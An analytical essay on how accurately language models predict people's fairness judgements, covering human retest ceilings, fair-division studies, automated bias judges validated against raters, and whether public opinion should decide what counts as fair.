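Some developers ask a language model how people would answer a survey, because this is cheaper than asking people. They need human answers to check how accurate the model is. Others use human ratings to check an automated judge, a model that scores other models' outputs for bias. A bank could go further and treat the public's answer as correct when it chooses a lending model.

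Each of these uses requires more than the one before. To test predictions, researchers only need answers steady enough to predict. To check a judge, they also need answers that measure bias, since a judge that copied people's misreadings would otherwise pass the test. To decide what is fair, they also need a reason these people's opinion should settle the question.

### How accurate can a prediction be?

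On the kidney pairs that divided opinion, people gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time. If everyone is equally consistent on a yes-or-no question about fairness, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would match about 86% of the answers. A model could do better only if it also predicted when people would depart from their usual answer.

Now ask each person twice. The two answers match if both are the usual one or neither is:

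0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

A person's first answer therefore predicts their second less well than the perfect model does, because the first may differ from the answer they usually give.

A model's score is hard to interpret without both numbers. Suppose a model matches 78% of answers. A reader who sees only the 76% may conclude that the model has reached the limit, or even that it knows people better than they know themselves. The 86% shows that the model falls short, but not that it does slightly better than the person's own earlier answer would have.

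A person's two answers to one of those kidney pairs matched about 80% of the time, rather than the 76% expected if everyone were equally steady. This retest agreement alone isn't enough to calculate the ceiling exactly. But if people's views stay the same and they don't repeat their first answer from memory, the ceiling lies between the retest agreement and its square root, however many answers the question offers. For an agreement of 80%, that is between 80% and 89%.

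Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected the figures needed for such a comparison. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using an AI interviewer, and had a model imitate each person. The participants also answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered them again two weeks later. A late-2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

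| Source of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model told the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model scores 72.8%, which is 92% of the retest figure. That ratio overstates the model's performance, because the ceiling could be as high as 89% and always giving the most common answer already scores 59.3%. The model covers between 45% and 67% of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, depending on where the ceiling is. Knowing only a person's demographics adds about one point to the baseline.

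Participants also played economic games for real money, including one in which they divided a sum with another person. These choices are closer to judgements of fairness than most of the survey questions, and the interviews did not help the model predict them. Its average error was 0.29 with the interviews and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeat choices.

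Estimating a ceiling is difficult even with plenty of data. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds that the estimated human ceiling for emotion labels varies substantially with the estimation method. It recommends claiming that a model reaches some percentage of the ceiling only if this holds under the most cautious estimate, and otherwise reporting a range.

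### One answer for everybody

The 86% ceiling applies to a model that knows who is answering. Many systems give everyone the same output. Suppose 70% of people usually call a lending model unfair and 30% usually call it fair, and each person gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The share of "unfair" answers is then

0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 0.64

A system that always outputs "unfair" matches 64% of the answers, and no system that treats all respondents alike can do better. A system can gain the other 22 percentage points only by learning about individual respondents.

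Researchers sometimes use agreement between people as the limit instead. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, after finding that annotators nearly always agreed with themselves more than with each other. It is a useful rough guide, but a system can exceed it when both are measured in raw percentages. In the example, two randomly chosen people agree 54% of the time, while the system that always says "unfair" scores ten points higher.

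A model's published score can greatly overstate how well it matches individual people's judgements. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied models that detect toxic comments. Developers usually combine several people's labels into one verdict and score the model against that. Models had reached 0.95 this way, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the paper instead compared predictions with each person's usual answer, even a hypothetical classifier that got every combined verdict right scored only 0.73. The same correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

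Models that predict each rater separately can avoid this limit, but they predict some raters less accurately than others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that having fewer labels from a rater made no significant difference, but errors were larger for raters who disagreed more with others. Some of these raters may answer too erratically for any model to predict well. Others may firmly hold unusual views that the models failed to learn. If researchers published retest agreement separately for the raters who disagree most, readers could tell how much of the error was avoidable.

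### Fifteen hundred answers about pirate treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the 150 people who had judged shares of pirate treasure in Hosseini and colleagues' earlier survey. Every model got the same ten questions as each person, in the same order, with the earlier exchanges kept in context. Each model gave about 1,500 answers, each paired with one human answer. The people answered in spring 2024, while most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, is from 2026.

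| Respondent | Answers matching the paired person | Share counted as fair: "acceptable?" | Share counted as fair: "keep or swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |

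(The last two columns cover the versions of the survey that showed everyone's shares.)

A crude rule that calls every share acceptable and takes every swap offered would have done better than any of these models. It matches about 71% of the human verdicts when each answer is counted as either fair or unfair. The rule has the advantage of hindsight, because someone had to look at the human answers to devise it. Still, a model that matches 67% has not shown that it can tell which shares people will consider fair.

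Han and colleagues also use the most common human answer to each question as a baseline. But the survey had 372 questions, so only about four people answered each one. If four people answered by tossing a coin, their most common answer would match 69% of their answers on average, because the baseline is scored against the same answers that set it. Nobody asked these participants the same question twice, so the highest achievable agreement is unknown.

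Offering a swap instead of asking whether the share was acceptable lowered the rate of answers counted as fair by 42 points for people and 37 points for Phi-4-14B. The rate hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it rose by 21 points for DeepSeek-R1. Accepting a share is different from preferring it, so a model that answers both questions the same way may fail to reflect a real difference, though a developer might welcome its consistency.

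GPT-5.6-Terra seems to miss the human benchmark by being strict. It accepted every envy-free division, while people accepted 81% of them. Some other divisions met only a weaker standard, for example, that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. People accepted 39% to 48% of these, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted at most about 4%. When items can't be split, an envy-free division may not exist. A strict model that negotiates for someone could then turn down every available deal, including some the person would have accepted.

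When a swap would have helped another pirate but left the participant worse off, people also made it more often than most models did: 17% of the time, while six of the seven models never did. Han and colleagues connect this with concern for others, though a participant who misread the values could have made the same choice.

Training on human answers did not solve the problem. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4-14B on 1,190 of the answers and tested it on questions it had not seen. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with all the shares visible, the trained model matched people more often, but only because it now said yes every time. It had stopped distinguishing good shares from bad ones, which would be a serious failure in a judge. A developer who looked only at the match with people would have counted the change as progress.

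### Finding a fair division or recognising one

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) studies how models divide goods among other people, instead of how they judge their own share. It illustrates the possible aims with two people and three items, A, B and C. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
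|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | C | A | 35, 35 |
| Envy-free | A | B | 45, 40 |
| Efficient | A and C | B | 80, 40 |

The equal division leaves B unused, and the first person would rather have A. The envy-free division wastes C. The efficient division wastes nothing, and neither person could gain without the other losing, but the second person would prefer the first person's two items.

The study used ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human participants, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. All four models date from 2024. One division can satisfy several aims, so the rows do not add up to 100%:

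| Who chose | As equal as possible | Envy-free | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 39.7% |

Most problems had only one equal division but several envy-free ones, and one problem had 28, so we can't conclude that people care more about avoiding envy than about equality. Comparing people with models is safer because both faced the same problems. People chose equal divisions more than three times as often as any model did.

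Some of this difference may come from the models' limited skill at solving the problems. The models often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to an equal result. For five problems, Hosseini and Khanna therefore had the models choose from a menu of four or five finished divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never chose it. So GPT-4o's and Claude's failure to produce equal divisions themselves is poor evidence of indifference to equality. Measuring how closely their choices match human ones would require people to choose from the same menus.

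A model's resemblance to people also depends on the task. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants with 1,159 adults in a game where an observer can pay to punish unfairness. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 behaved more like people than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did. But DeepSeek-R1 resembled people least of all the models in the table on the pirate treasure task. A developer who wants to predict judgements about loans would therefore have to test the model on such judgements.

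### Is the judge better than one rater?

Automated judges are attractive because reading thousands of long answers is slow and expensive. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) used an automated judge to build and score a test of 407 questions. Each model answers several versions of a question that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a co-founder wants an email proposing how to divide a company's shares. Grok-4 proposed 40% for a male founder and an equal third for a female one. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated such differences from 1 (no bias) to 5 (strong bias).

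To check the judge, Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people online. Each person saw a control item containing the same summary twice, and 26 of the 75 failed to answer that there was no difference. After removing two more who gave nearly constant ratings, the researchers analysed the other 47. Even these people found the task hard. When two or more rated the same item, their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale.

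The gaps between the judge's score and an individual's were distributed much like the gaps between two individuals' scores. Staab and colleagues conclude that the judge behaves like the average human rater. This is a weaker result than matching the mean score of several raters, which is much more accurate than the average rater's score.

Suppose each person's score scatters around a shared consensus with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the errors are independent. The gap between two people then has a standard deviation of

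√(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13

A judge that always gave the consensus score would differ from an individual by only 0.8, since only the individual's score would contain an error. If the judge instead differs from people as much as they differ from each other, its errors must be about as large as one person's. Averaging three people's scores would reduce the error to 0.46. Agreeing with people as closely as they agree with each other therefore justifies using the judge in place of one rater, but not in place of a panel.

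Errors of this size may not matter much when comparing whole models, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of questions. A bias in the judge would not cancel out, and comparing the judge with people reveals such a bias only if they don't share it. The human raters also read only short summaries of the models' answers, written by GPT-5.2, while the judge read the answers in full. If the summaries left out a patronising tone, no rater could have objected to it.

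People's average scores also varied less than the judge's. They were higher where the judge's bias scores were low and somewhat lower where the judge's were high. Staab and colleagues attribute this partly to the summaries. But random error in the judge's scores would have the same effect, because extreme scores are more likely than others to be partly due to chance. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 score the questions about sex, and its scores were close to GPT-5-mini's. This makes a quirk of one model less likely, though both models may have learned to miss the same biases.

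A better test would include some items whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers could take two identical emails and change one founder's share from 33% to 40%, then see whether the judge and the raters notice. The trap question already covers the opposite case, where the right score is 1. Showing each rater a few items twice would help separate random error from disagreement about what counts as bias. If people disagree about that, the developer has to decide whose view the judge should follow.

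### Should the public decide?

Even a perfect record of public opinion would not show that the public is right. People who want popular judgement to be the standard argue that the public has to live with the decisions, that experts can't agree on a definition of fairness, and that a theory of justice has to be tested against people's intuitions.

The first argument supports giving people a say, but not necessarily the final word. It also supports giving more of a say to those most affected. A general survey gives them little weight, because few respondents have ever waited in jail for a bail decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) offers one remedy, a system that learns to predict each rater's labels and then lets the developer specify a jury, for example one with more women and Black jurors to judge online harassment. In a trial, practitioners' juries changed 14% of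 the system's classifications. The developer still chooses the jury, but the choice is at least visible.

The second argument needs more support, because disagreement among experts doesn't usually make the public right. A poll wouldn't settle a dispute between physicists, for example. But the dispute over fairness definitions is largely about values, and a computer science degree gives no special authority over those. Training in ethics may also help less than one would hope, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the questions influenced philosophers too. Experts do know which combinations of definitions are impossible, and these remain impossible even if most people want them.

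The third argument has the longest history. Han and colleagues trace experiments on fair division back to Yaari and Bar-Hillel, who argued in 1984 that theories of distributive justice must fit people's moral intuitions. In their best-known example, two people divide grapefruit and avocados, from which their bodies extract different amounts of a vitamin. Most respondents chose the division that gave both people the same amount of the vitamin. When the same numbers described how much the two people liked the fruit, far fewer chose that division. A theory based only on the numbers cannot explain why needs and tastes should be treated differently. This is a good reason to take intuitions seriously, since respondents' intuitions reflected a distinction missing from the theory.

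The philosopher John Rawls also tested theories of justice against judgements, but only against "considered" ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. If a principle explains most of the remaining judgements but conflicts with a few, a person may revise either the principle or those judgements, and continues until they fit together. Rawls asked readers to test the theory against their own considered judgements, and did not count how many people agreed.

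### Is a survey answer a considered judgement?

Many answers in fairness studies would fail Rawls's test. Some respondents misunderstood the definition they were rating, some had just received an unfavourable decision from the algorithm they were judging, and many reversed their answers when the choice was close.

Researchers could remove such answers and count only the confident ones. But the remaining answers may show the public's considered judgement only about models that nobody would have chosen anyway, and not about the ones a bank is choosing between.

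A more constructive reply is to let people deliberate. They can learn what each definition permits, hear from those who disagree, and answer after they have had time to think. They need to use that time well, since a 15-second pause did not reduce the order effect among philosophers. A researcher could ask participants to describe a case in which their preferred definition gives an uncomfortable result, then ask whether they still accept the definition. Someone who prefers demographic parity, for example, would have to consider that a perfectly accurate model can violate it. An answer that participants still give a month later deserves more consideration.

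However, after a weekend of deliberating about error rates, a panel no longer thinks like the public it came from. If the panel approves a lending model that most customers would not approve, the bank can say that informed people accept the model, but not that its customers do.

### What if the majority is prejudiced?

Careful deliberation doesn't guarantee that people will be fair to a group they dislike, and adding more respondents can make the result less fair. Suppose there is a right answer, and each of 101 people independently finds it with a probability of 55%. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, is a mathematical argument for trusting large samples. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time,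 and the majority of 1,001 almost never. A larger sample averages out random mistakes but not a shared prejudice, so a prejudiced answer can look like a clear result.

Researchers can look for prejudice by swapping the names of the groups and leaving everything else the same. When Harrison and colleagues did this with their bail models, the workers showed one of their preferences clearly only when white defendants were disadvantaged. Such a result suggests prejudice but doesn't prove it, because someone may think that a history of discrimination justifies treating the two cases differently. Researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

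The law is the usual protection against a prejudiced majority. An American lender may not refuse someone a loan because of race, whatever a survey finds. Legal limits also protect minorities whose views disappear when researchers average everyone's answers. But majorities elect lawmakers, so a widespread prejudice can get into the law too. And although the law forbids some grounds for a decision, it doesn't specify, for most purposes, which error rates should be equal. People sometimes want more protection than the law provides, as nearly all of Luo and colleagues' participants did.

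### Does approval make a decision fair?

An informed majority that shows no sign of prejudice could still be wrong. Large majorities once accepted laws that kept women from voting. If approval made a practice fair, those laws were fair until opinion changed, and the first people to call them unfair were mistaken, which hardly anyone believes. Srivastava and colleagues' descriptive approach avoids this problem as long as it only reports what people think, but a developer who builds the favoured definition into a model does face it.

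One way to defend popular judgement is to treat it as evidence of what is fair, as several witnesses' accounts are evidence of what happened. On this view, people's approval doesn't make a model fair, and later evidence can overturn their judgement. But this defence depends on people being right more often than not, which is hard to check without some other way of knowing what is fair. Clear cases can help a little with that check. If respondents don't object when a model rejects one of two identical applicants at random, nobody should trust their judgement on harder cases.

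The other answer is that people can have a right to make a decision even if they get it wrong. A bad government is still legitimate if voters chose it. Where reasonable people disagree and someone has to act, a fair procedure may be the best available way to decide. This seems to me the stronger answer for elections, but it doesn't apply well to surveys.

In a survey, researchers choose the options, respondents are accountable to no one, and people who lose out cannot appeal. A legislature or regulator could adopt the result, but its authority would then come from that body.

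A bank could still give public judgement a limited role. It would first rule out any lending model that breaks the law, and any combination of fairness definitions that cannot all be met given its applicants' base rates. An informed panel that includes past applicants could then choose among the remaining models, and the bank could publish how the panel split and why. The panel's choice would give the bank a good reason to use one lawful model over another, but it would not show that the model had treated a particular applicant fairly. Refused applicants would still need a way to challenge the decision.
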